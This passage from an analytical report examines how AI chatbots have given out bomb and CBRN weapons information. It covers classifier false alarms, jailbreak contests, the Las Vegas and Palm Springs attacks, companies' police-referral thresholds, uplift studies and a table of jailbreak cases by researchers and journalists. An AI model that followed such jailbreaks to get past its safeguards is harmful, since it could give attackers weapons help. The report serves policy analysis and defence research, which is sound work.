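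Covering more subjects leads to more false alarms. The early version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, while a version with the wider CBRN rules had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%.

Most of the people a filter blocks will be innocent, even if the filter is very accurate. If one conversation in 100,000 came from someone seriously trying to build a weapon, and the filter caught every one of them with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, about 98% of the blocked conversations would still be harmless. A company that treated each block as a sign of bad intent would mostly investigate scientists and students.

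Both companies try to solve this by exempting people they trust. Anthropic can lift some filters for organisations after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, and it continues to monitor them. In June 2025, OpenAI announced plans to give approved institutions fuller access for biological research. It has since offered to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for trusted developers working on defences such as the early detection of outbreaks.

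Exemptions suit a national laboratory much better than a student or a small company without an established relationship with Anthropic. They also create a weak point, since an attacker could steal a trusted customer's access. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because it watches for leaked credentials.

Security researchers set off the filters as part of their work. Anthropic gives its bounty participants separate, free access to the model for authorised testing, but someone who runs the same tests from a personal account will look much like an attacker.

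### What a company's own tests can prove

Anthropic chose the questions, the grading and the definition of success in its contests. Its reported failures, including four universal jailbreaks, are therefore more convincing than its reported successes, because a company has no obvious reason to invent failures of its own product.

When testers find no universal jailbreak, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and how much time they had. Testers in the 2025 demo found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, they would have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The 2026 result, in which testers found none, is therefore compatible with a system no stronger than the one in the demo, although testers had also learned a good deal about attacking classifiers by then.

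The system in a test may also differ from the one on sale. Anthropic warned in May 2025 that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the demo and that it had aimed for fewer false alarms, either of which could make them easier to beat. As a partial check, it replayed successful attacks from an early bounty against the version it was preparing to release. That version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that nobody had fully broken, but attackers would have designed new attacks for the new version.

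Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said his group had unintentionally found a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, quotes him but gives no details of the test, so readers can't tell whether it involved the biological questions that companies guard against most heavily.

Trager was commenting on two classifiers that OpenAI had released in October 2025 for anyone to download. Researchers can test these without OpenAI's permission and publish what they find. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, pointed out that attackers can study them just as freely. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute thought the openness would cause some trouble at first but strengthen defences in the long term. Anthropic keeps the details of its classifiers confidential,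 which makes an attacker's work harder but leaves the public to rely on Anthropic and the testers it invites.

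## Police and company records of people who sought instructions

Police and company records concern people who may have wanted to use the weapons instructions they sought, whereas reporters, auditors and bounty hunters ask for such instructions to test whether chatbots will provide them. Few of these records are public. The two best-documented attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot both happened in the United States in 2025.

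### The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, January 2025

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck carrying explosive material to the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the truck exploded. The police first counted seven injured bystanders, but their final report gives six, according to The Black Vault, a site that archives government documents.

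Six days later, the police showed reporters questions Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT. Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren said Livelsberger had used the chatbot to plan the attack, according to Scripps News' *Investigators*. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the "first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT helped someone build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned Livelsberger against harmful or illegal activities.

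McMahill and OpenAI could both be right, since public information can still help someone build a bomb. The police described the questions but not ChatGPT's answers (Fortune, 2025), so outsiders can't judge how much the answers helped, check OpenAI's description of them, or see whether the warnings were prominent.

The police did not allege a jailbreak. The questions they showed were in plain English and had none of the usual jailbreak wording, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter then put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). The chatbot answered 21 in depth and refused one, citing its usage policies. Livelsberger may have received different answers, but the test is good evidence that he didn't need a jailbreak.

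Specialists disagreed about whether this was a failure. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought a company would want its model to "just shut down" some of the content. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University saw no sign of a fundamental fault, but said he would worry if ChatGPT had supplied hard-to-get information about a biological weapon.

Livelsberger asked ChatGPT his questions on 27 December, five days before the explosion. He bought two firearms that day and explosive material the next, so the answers came early enough to influence at least some of his purchases, though it is unclear whether they did. Federal investigators could not establish what ignited the explosives, which makes it harder to connect the device to ChatGPT's answers.

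McMahill also said he didn't believe an agency could have flagged the questions before the attack. Authorities don't normally see ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI was better placed to notice, particularly as Livelsberger sent at least 17 prompts about explosives and firearms within an hour. Neither OpenAI in its statement nor police at their briefing said whether the company's monitoring had detected the prompts.

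More details may never become public. The police recovered Livelsberger's chat history from a phone, but on 9 January the Department of Defense classified his manifesto and federal authorities took over the case. The police published a 78-page report in November 2025, in which Fox News found few new details.

### The Palm Springs clinic bombing, May 2025

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people. Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent.

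The official evidence that Bartkus used a chatbot comes from the criminal case against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of sending him explosive ingredients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges*, "records from an AI chat application" showed that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. He did this research three days before Park came to stay with him in January, almost four months before the bombing.

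The department didn't name the chatbot, describe its answers or mention a jailbreak, so outsiders have even less to examine than in Las Vegas. Reporters couldn't repeat the questions on the same product, and no company had to explain publicly why its chatbot had answered. "AI chat application" could mean a chatbot with strong safeguards or one with almost none.

Published accounts also differ on who used the chatbot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* and some press reports attribute the research to both men, while the Justice Department's announcement mentions only Bartkus. The announcement is the better source because it summarises the affidavit filed with the complaint.

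Bartkus seems to have known a good deal about explosives already. *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube*, a summary of ABC News reporting by MCAC, a Maryland government centre, describes an archived YouTube channel believed to be his. Its videos went back at least six years and suggested experiments with homemade explosives. Relatives told investigators that he and Park had been "running experiments" in the garage, and Park allegedly supplied much of the material. His experience and Park's help probably mattered more to the attack than one session of research with a chatbot.

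*Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (OPB, 2025) reports that investigators couldn't conclusively establish what the bomb contained. They would therefore struggle to show that Bartkus had followed the chatbot's advice, even with a complete transcript. A trial might have made more of the conversation public, but Park died in federal custody weeks after his arrest, according to the Florida television station WSVN.

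### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a much larger group, hundreds of ChatGPT users, but the published summaries don't connect any of them to an attack. Pearl dates their questions about biological weapons and poisons to the summer of 2025, whereas The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as arriving since then. If there were 500 users, that would be about 40 a week over three months, but fewer than 10 a week over a year.

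Either figure is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It is also a minimum, because OpenAI can't count people whose questions it didn't notice.

OpenAI's employees kept finding problematic answers after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some were step-by-step guides that employees said a high school biology student could follow. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges, and people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the experts had judged some "deadly accurate".

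That is a serious finding, but "some" could mean three answers or a hundred. The summaries also don't separate accurate answers about poisons from those about pathogens. OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons, and a correct answer about a poison that could kill one person is much less alarming than one about a pathogen that could start an epidemic.

The report also described a disagreement over how cautious GPT-5 should be. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally rated the model high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

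The executives' concern about over-refusal was reasonable, and the lower rating might also have been justified if further tests had shown that GPT-5 was less capable than OpenAI had feared. But in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems had said the company needed "near perfection" in this area. If the experts were right about the answers, OpenAI fell well short of that standard within months.

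OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. The company told the newspaper that it refers such questions to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger, so it presumably decided that none of these users met that standard. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

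The suspensions support OpenAI's claim that it can identify such attempts, at least some of the time. They are weaker evidence that it can disrupt these attempts, because some users already had detailed answers when they lost their accounts, and they could try another company's chatbot the same day.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reported such cases. In September 2026 it said it had blocked users whose activity it linked to potential bioweapons research, according to *Anthropic Blocks Users After Claude Is Linked to Potential Bioweapons Research* (Eastman, 2026). The word "potential" matters because legitimate vaccine research can resemble the early stages of work on a weapon.

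### Why these records are better evidence of use than of cause

GAO's tests show what a persistent person can extract from a chatbot, but not whether dangerous people try to, because the investigators did not intend to build a bomb. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases show that some people planning attacks do consult chatbots. OpenAI's records suggest that many others have asked about more dangerous weapons, although an unknown number were probably curious, testing the system or writing fiction.

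The evidence from Las Vegas suggests that Livelsberger asked plain questions, and officials have not alleged a jailbreak in either attack. Security firms and bounty programmes concentrate on clever jailbreaks, but better resistance to these might have made no difference to him. Other attackers may need jailbreaks more. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups use every major chatbot and jailbreak them when necessary.

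It is much harder to show that a chatbot made an attack possible, because that requires establishing what the attacker would have done without it. The AI Incident Database applies a "but-for" test, under which an event counts only if the harm would not have occurred without the AI system. Its editors doubted that the Las Vegas case met this test. They wrote in *Incident 886* that ChatGPT's role "appears to be secondary" and that they included the case because it was one of the first prominent ones of its kind. Their entry on Palm Springs refers readers to the same discussion.

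Each attack happens only once, so detectives can't use a control group, as GAO could have, to find out what difference a chatbot made.

A chatbot might also contribute to an attack without being necessary to it. It could save an attacker a week of reading, correct a mistake or make a hesitant person more confident. The but-for test would not count these effects unless the attack would not have happened without them. The most convincing evidence of a smaller contribution would be a distinctive detail, perhaps an error, that appeared in both the chatbot's answer and the finished device. For the Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases, the public has neither the chatbot's answers nor a full reconstruction of the device.

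Police and company records have different gaps. Police usually start with an attack and work backwards, so they don't hear about a person who gave up after a chatbot refused to help. A company starts with a suspicious question and often doesn't know what the user does after it bans the account. OpenAI may not know whether any of the hundreds of people it suspended later obtained materials, and the police can't easily find out if they never receive the names.

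### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's threshold

The best public account of how OpenAI decides whether to call the police comes from a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an attacker killed eight people. OpenAI would presumably apply the same referral rules to someone asking about explosives or CBRN weapons, though this case involved neither.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the British Columbia mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that it banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the ban came more than seven months before the attack.

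About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that acts for plaintiffs and so has an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but it bases these claims on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, and OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", the German broadcaster DW reported.

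OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be both credible and imminent. Requiring imminence is reasonable when a user says he is about to leave the house with a gun, but it works much less well for weapons that take a long time to make. Bartkus researched explosions almost four months before he attacked, and Anthropic expects someone trying to build a biological weapon to need answers over weeks or months. A company that waits until such an attack is imminent will probably miss the best time to prevent it.

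British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September 2026, alleging that the company had chosen not to warn the police. The allegations are untested, and *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

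Canada's government had already introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026), an advocate said the bill's effectiveness would depend on the details. Two important details are whether the duty includes telling the police and how sure a company has to be before it does so.

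### Should companies have to report users?

The main argument for a duty to report is that the company may be the only one that knows. Before the Palm Springs bombing, Bartkus talked to people in online groups and posted videos of his experiments. The city's police chief, Andy Mills, said those people must have known he was up to something and should have reported him, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other participants who could raise the alarm if the company bans the user and tells nobody.

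The most obvious objection to reporting users to the police is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their worst thoughts, and many would stop if they expected the police to read the conversation. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the dispute as one between reporting threats of violence and protecting users' confidentiality. A global company would also have to decide which police to tell, because reporting a user to an accountable police force is quite different from reporting one to a government that jails its critics.

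False alarms are the other big problem. Crime writers, chemistry students and parents of toddlers all ask about poisons. So do people who are thinking about suicide, and an unexpected police visit could make things worse for them. A law that punished companies for missing an attacker, but not for reporting a harmless student, would encourage companies to report almost everyone who asks.

This objection is weaker for biological weapons than for violence in general. If OpenAI had reported 500 people in a year, the world's police forces would together have received fewer than ten reports a week. Police could have looked into all of them, even if 499 of the 500 people were harmless. Angry or violent remarks are far more common, and a duty to report all of them could make it hard for police to find the few that mattered.

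Police would still be looking into 499 innocent people and intruding on their privacy. But a narrow duty seems easier to defend than a general one or none. It could cover users who persistently seek instructions for weapons capable of mass casualties, and apply to credible dangers whether or not they are imminent. It could also require a trained person to review each case first. Companies could keep the stricter threshold for everything else.

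Such a duty might push some dangerous users towards open-weight models, which no company monitors, but bans already give them a reason to switch. People planning an attack also aren't always careful; Livelsberger, for example, left his chat history on his phone.

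## Whether the instructions would have worked

The public has never seen ChatGPT's answers to Livelsberger. In other cases, specialists have read a chatbot's instructions, and in one of them they built what the instructions described.

A jailbreak shows only that the chatbot complied. Its answer may be wrong, or it may be correct but make no difference because the person could have found the same information with a search engine, or lacks the skill and materials to use it. For example, a chatbot that never refused but knew almost no chemistry would be nearly useless to a bomb maker. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that an answer was correct and that it made someone more able to cause harm, but most published cases have evidence only of compliance.

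### What specialists made of the answers

The retired research scientist who reviewed Amadon's bomb instructions judged them largely accurate. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers about biological weapons that NBC News had obtained from oss-120b, one of the two open-weight models that answered nearly all of the network's forbidden requests. Individual steps often seemed correct to her, though some were technically advanced. But the steps appeared to come from different sources, and she thought they would be unlikely to work as a complete set.

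A chatbot's instructions can be accurate at every step and still fail if the steps come from different procedures, just as a loaf can fail when a cook follows the first half of one bread recipe and the second half of another. Someone checking each step against a textbook would miss this mistake, and so might an automatic grader that gives a point for each accurate detail. Reporters who want to know whether an answer is dangerous need a reviewer who has done similar work and can judge whether the parts belong together, as Batalis could.

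Other experts were more alarmed by the exchanges that OpenAI's staff found after the release of GPT-5, and called some of the answers "deadly accurate". Batalis read a small sample from a different model, so the two assessments don't contradict each other. Most of the questions in OpenAI's records were also about poisons, and a correct answer about a poison can be much shorter than a plan for a biological weapon.

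All these reviewers judged text. An expert can spot an error in it, but may overlook a missing step because the step is obvious to anyone with experience.

### The device the BBC's specialists built

In April 2026, BBC journalists got past the safeguards of versions of Grok and Gemini and obtained detailed bomb-making guides, according to *BBC Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). Licensed specialists then built a device and detonated it at a controlled site. Brigadier Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, called the instructions credible for making a viable device, according to *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24.

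This test is the best public evidence that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions can be correct, but it is weaker evidence of what an amateur could do with them. Licensed specialists can obtain materials legally, recognise a dangerous mistake before making it, and fill a gap in the text almost without noticing. The test would have been more informative if the specialists had recorded every point where they had to correct or complete the instructions.

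Faisal reports that most of the models refused when the BBC tried the same techniques again four months later. In October the AI safety firm FAR.AI used similar techniques and still got detailed information from many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini.

Google replied that the model the BBC had tested earlier was no longer available, that its latest updates block known jailbreaking methods, and that it supports standards for advanced AI. The refusals in the BBC's second round of tests give this some support. But FAR.AI's results came later, and Google's claim about known methods doesn't cover new variations. Outsiders would need to know which version of Gemini FAR.AI tested to judge whether Google's latest updates would have prevented those results. Grok's maker did not respond to the BBC.

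The British government pointed out that strict laws govern explosives, and said it expects platforms to prevent people from manipulating their systems for illegal purposes. The laws matter here because correct instructions are of little use to someone who can't get the materials, though the attackers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs did get them.

### Why biology is different

Instructions that are mostly right are more likely to be good enough for a crude bomb than for a biological weapon. Procedures for making explosives are comparatively short, and the maker soon finds out whether a device works, though often at great personal risk. Biological work involves living material that has to survive many stages, sometimes over weeks, and an early mistake may go unnoticed until the end.

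Much of the difficulty in biology is practical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the premise that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Specialists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising healthy cells by sight.

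Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also points out that a bomb harms people near it, whereas a virus could spread far beyond the first victims. It describes such an attack as unlikely but potentially very severe, and argues that cheaper genetic material and standard laboratory kits have made the physical side easier. So even a small amount of help with biology could matter more than a lot of help with a petrol bomb.

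No one could responsibly repeat the BBC's test with a biological weapon. The closest available substitutes are uplift studies, in which researchers ask volunteers to write plans, answer difficult questions or carry out harmless laboratory work, and compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet.

### What "4.7 times the odds" means

The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

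Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If 10 people in 100 succeed, the odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 doesn't usually multiply the number of successes by 4.7, and the practical effect depends on how well people do without help:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
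| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |

These are illustrations, not the Institute's results. The ratio alone is not enough to tell whether AI made a very rare achievement slightly less rare or made a difficult task routine.

The Institute uses "feasible" in a fairly demanding sense. It scores AI-generated protocols from 1 to 10, and anything below 5 lacks at least one essential component. It also had some protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores. This partly addresses Batalis's concern about correct steps that don't fit together, but it doesn't establish that the novices could have followed their own protocols, which is a separate skill from writing them.

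### Planning a weapon on paper

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial closer to the danger it worries about. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so they didn't need a jailbreak. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

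On average, the internet-only group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic therefore put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times. This is a ratio of scores, so it doesn't mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon. Every plan, including those written with Claude, contained critical failures. A plan can score well overall and still fail because of a step it gets wrong.

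The groups were also very small. Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that group's true average were 38%, the top of this range, the uplift from Opus 4 would be about 1.7 times. If it were 12%, the bottom, the uplift would be more than 5 times. Anthropic regarded uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. The measured uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. With so few participants, that was reasonable.

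Earlier trials had found smaller effects. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test with 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The improvements with GPT-4 were small and not statistically significant. Anthropic mentions a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model, and attributes its own stronger result to better models. That is plausible, although the trials also differed in their participants, marking and whether the models could refuse.

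*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) covers a wider range of work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also attempted.

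The comparison with experts is imperfect because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. The experts might have done better with more time. The comparison between the two groups of novices is fairer, but ten of the 57 novices did most of the written and multiple-choice work, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals.

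AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Some novices evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This limited how much the models helped novices in 2025, but it is a weak barrier because people get better at using chatbots with practice.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference in this study. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to both useful and harmful biology. Many of the questions had legitimate uses, and companies allow chatbots to discuss such subjects in general terms, so the figure doesn't show how many participants could have got weapons instructions. It does suggest that a person could learn a good deal of the relevant science without a jailbreak.

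### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from eight weeks of practical work. In the study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

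The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | AI and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

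Almost none of the novices in either group completed all three tasks, and AI made no measurable difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted in a survey that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

Because so few people finished, a trial like this would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is a better guide to the likely size of the effect than the difference between four successes and five.

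People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This made little difference to the outcome within eight weeks, but it might help someone who had a year.

The trial was easier than building a weapon in several ways. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process. They also switched off the companies' safety classifiers, so the participants had better access than an ordinary customer. But participants could work only during the daily four-hour sessions and couldn't ask another person for help, whereas real attackers in a group could help each other.

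### Poor hands or poor advice?

The obvious explanation for the laboratory result is that a chatbot can't teach someone to handle cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation because a video can show movements that are hard to describe. Two-fifths of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models are now up to 90% better than human experts at advising on problems in laboratory experiments, but a novice may not notice a problem to ask about.

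The chatbots were also often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and RAND, a research organisation. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection.

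According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of about 21%. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%. Some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with a bad decision at the computer.

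Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, the laboratory trial probably understates how much current chatbots can help a novice. But better advice would remove only one cause of failure, so many more novices wouldn't necessarily finish. Only another trial with people could establish how many would still fail for other reasons.

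SecureBio's staff have also challenged the idea that inexperience is a reliable defence. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes basic techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which can take years to develop. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and notes that school and university students learn these every year.

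The trial gives their argument partial support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far better than the researchers had expected. In a 2024 Anthropic trial, eight people also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. But 144 of the 153 people in the larger trial did not complete the central tasks, despite having the equipment, the materials and eight weeks of paid time. Even if each basic skill is easy to learn, most beginners may still fail at a long series of them.

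### "It's already on the internet"

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had provided publicly available information, and Google made a similar argument after CNN's tests. This argument has considerable merit.

Language models learn largely from public text, so instructions for a known weapon have usually appeared somewhere before a chatbot repeats them. Scientists publish their methods in detail so that others can reproduce the work. Batalis, who was not speaking for an AI company, told NBC News that "if you Google it, you will also find that same information". People made bombs long before chatbots existed, and the Palm Springs bomber seems to have experimented for years. A refusal prevents nothing if it merely sends such a person to a search engine, and the same filter gets in the way of toxicologists and students every day.

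The laboratory trial also supports the companies. People with only the internet completed the central tasks about as often as people with AI, which suggests that the chatbot added little to what a determined person could already find.

But public information can still be hard to use. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A chatbot can pick out the reliable sources and answer follow-up questions. Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, told NBC News that a lack of access to top experts had historically been a major obstacle for groups seeking biological weapons. Few experts would spend weeks answering a stranger's questions on the subject, and an expert might report the stranger to the police.

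The uplift studies directly test whether AI helps people beyond what is already public, because their control groups could also use the internet. People with AI did much better at writing protocols in the UK AI Security Institute's study, at planning in Anthropic's, and at solving problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The companies' argument therefore looks weak for planning and understanding, and considerably stronger for practical laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025. It also applies better to a single fact, such as whether a substance is poisonous, than to a long process in which a person has to choose between conflicting instructions.

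These trials all concern biology, so they can't settle the question for explosives, where the knowledge is older and the procedures are shorter. The companies' case is probably strongest for explosives. The BBC's test doesn't weaken that case much, because specialists could presumably have built a working device from a printed manual too.

### Hours instead of weeks or months

The most direct official answer to this argument is GAO's conclusion that the chatbots in its covert tests combined known information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

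A chatbot might increase the number of attacks by saving time, even if it gives only information that is already public. A person who is angry this week may have calmed down or given up by the time he has read enough to make a plan unaided. A long search also gives relatives, shopkeepers and the police more chances to notice.

The companies pointed out that GAO had no control group. "Weeks or months" may be a fair estimate for someone starting from nothing, but a capable researcher might need only a few days.

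GAO recorded a time of under 12 hours for each chatbot, but this also covers only producing the plans, not GAO's separate check of whether they were viable. An attacker would have to do some of this checking too or run a higher risk of failure. Either way, the practical saving is smaller than the difference between 12 hours and several months.

The best evidence of time savings measured against a control group again comes from the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues found that, over eight weeks, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it, but found no significant time saving on the other tasks. This doesn't refute GAO's estimate, because manual work can't speed up as much as reading and planning can.

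## Why the same failures recur

Companies released several generations of chatbots between 2023 and 2026, and many strengthened their safeguards. Yet new products kept giving out instructions their makers wanted them to withhold, so a fault in one model can't explain the recurring failures.

The table lists the main cases, including one from academic research. *Dark LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, reported a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tried. Dates refer to the test or event where known, and otherwise to publication.

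| Date | Product | Who found it | Hazard | Did an expert check the answers? | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Discord's Clyde | Users | Napalm, drugs, malware | No check reported | None recorded |
| September 2024 | ChatGPT | Amadon, a hacker | Explosives | Yes: largely accurate | No comment; bug bounty redirected him |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT | Las Vegas police | Explosives, firearms | No: answers not public | Said the information was already public |
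| February 2025 | Claude, in a public contest | Participants | Chemical weapons | Automated grader | Anthropic paid four winners $55,000 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | Linus Ekenstam, a developer | Chemical weapons | No check reported | Added some safeguards within days |
| May 2025 | Many leading models | Fire and colleagues | Many illegal activities | No check reported | Several silent; others called it out of scope |
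| August 2025 | GPT-5 | NeuralTrust and Tenable | Petrol bomb | No check reported | General statement |
| From summer 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's staff | Poisons, biological weapons | Yes: some "deadly accurate" | Suspended accounts; didn't tell the police |
| October 2025 | Four OpenAI models | NBC News | Explosives and CBRN weapons | Yes, ten answers: unlikely to work as a whole | No fix announced |
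| November to December 2025 | Ten chatbots | CNN and CCDH | Shootings, stabbings, bombings | Testers judged whether answers were actionable | Meta and Microsoft reported fixes; Google and OpenAI cited newer models |
| December 2025 | Two unnamed systems | UK AI Security Institute | Biological misuse | Testers compared them with an unguarded model's | Companies worked with the testers |
| January 2026 | Grok | LBC | Chemical and biological weapons | Specialists disagreed about their importance | Automated email |
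| Spring 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | GAO | A bomb, an attack on the power grid | Yes: enough to carry out an attack | All said they had since improved |
| April 2026 | Grok and Gemini | BBC | Explosives | Yes: specialists built a working device | Google cited updates; Grok's maker didn't reply |
| July 2026 | Kimi | Mindgard | Biological weapons, assassination | No check reported | Moonshot began a review |

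Nobody has shown that the Las Vegas or CNN cases involved a jailbreak, and the first Grok case may not have involved one. An explanation that covers only jailbreaks would therefore leave out some of the worst results.

### Knowledge that stays in the model

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that jailbreaks work because training gives a model the competing aims of being helpful and harmless, and because its safety training does not cover the full range of its abilities. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described this as a hypothesis and the reasons for specific failures as "insufficiently understood".

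Researchers have since studied how refusal works inside models, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In the models they examined, refusal often depended on a small part of the network, and the training that shaped it left the model's knowledge in place. Some also found that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model can therefore fail because it doesn't represent a dangerous request as harmful, or because it does and answers anyway. A company that only counts refusals can't tell which of these problems it has to fix.

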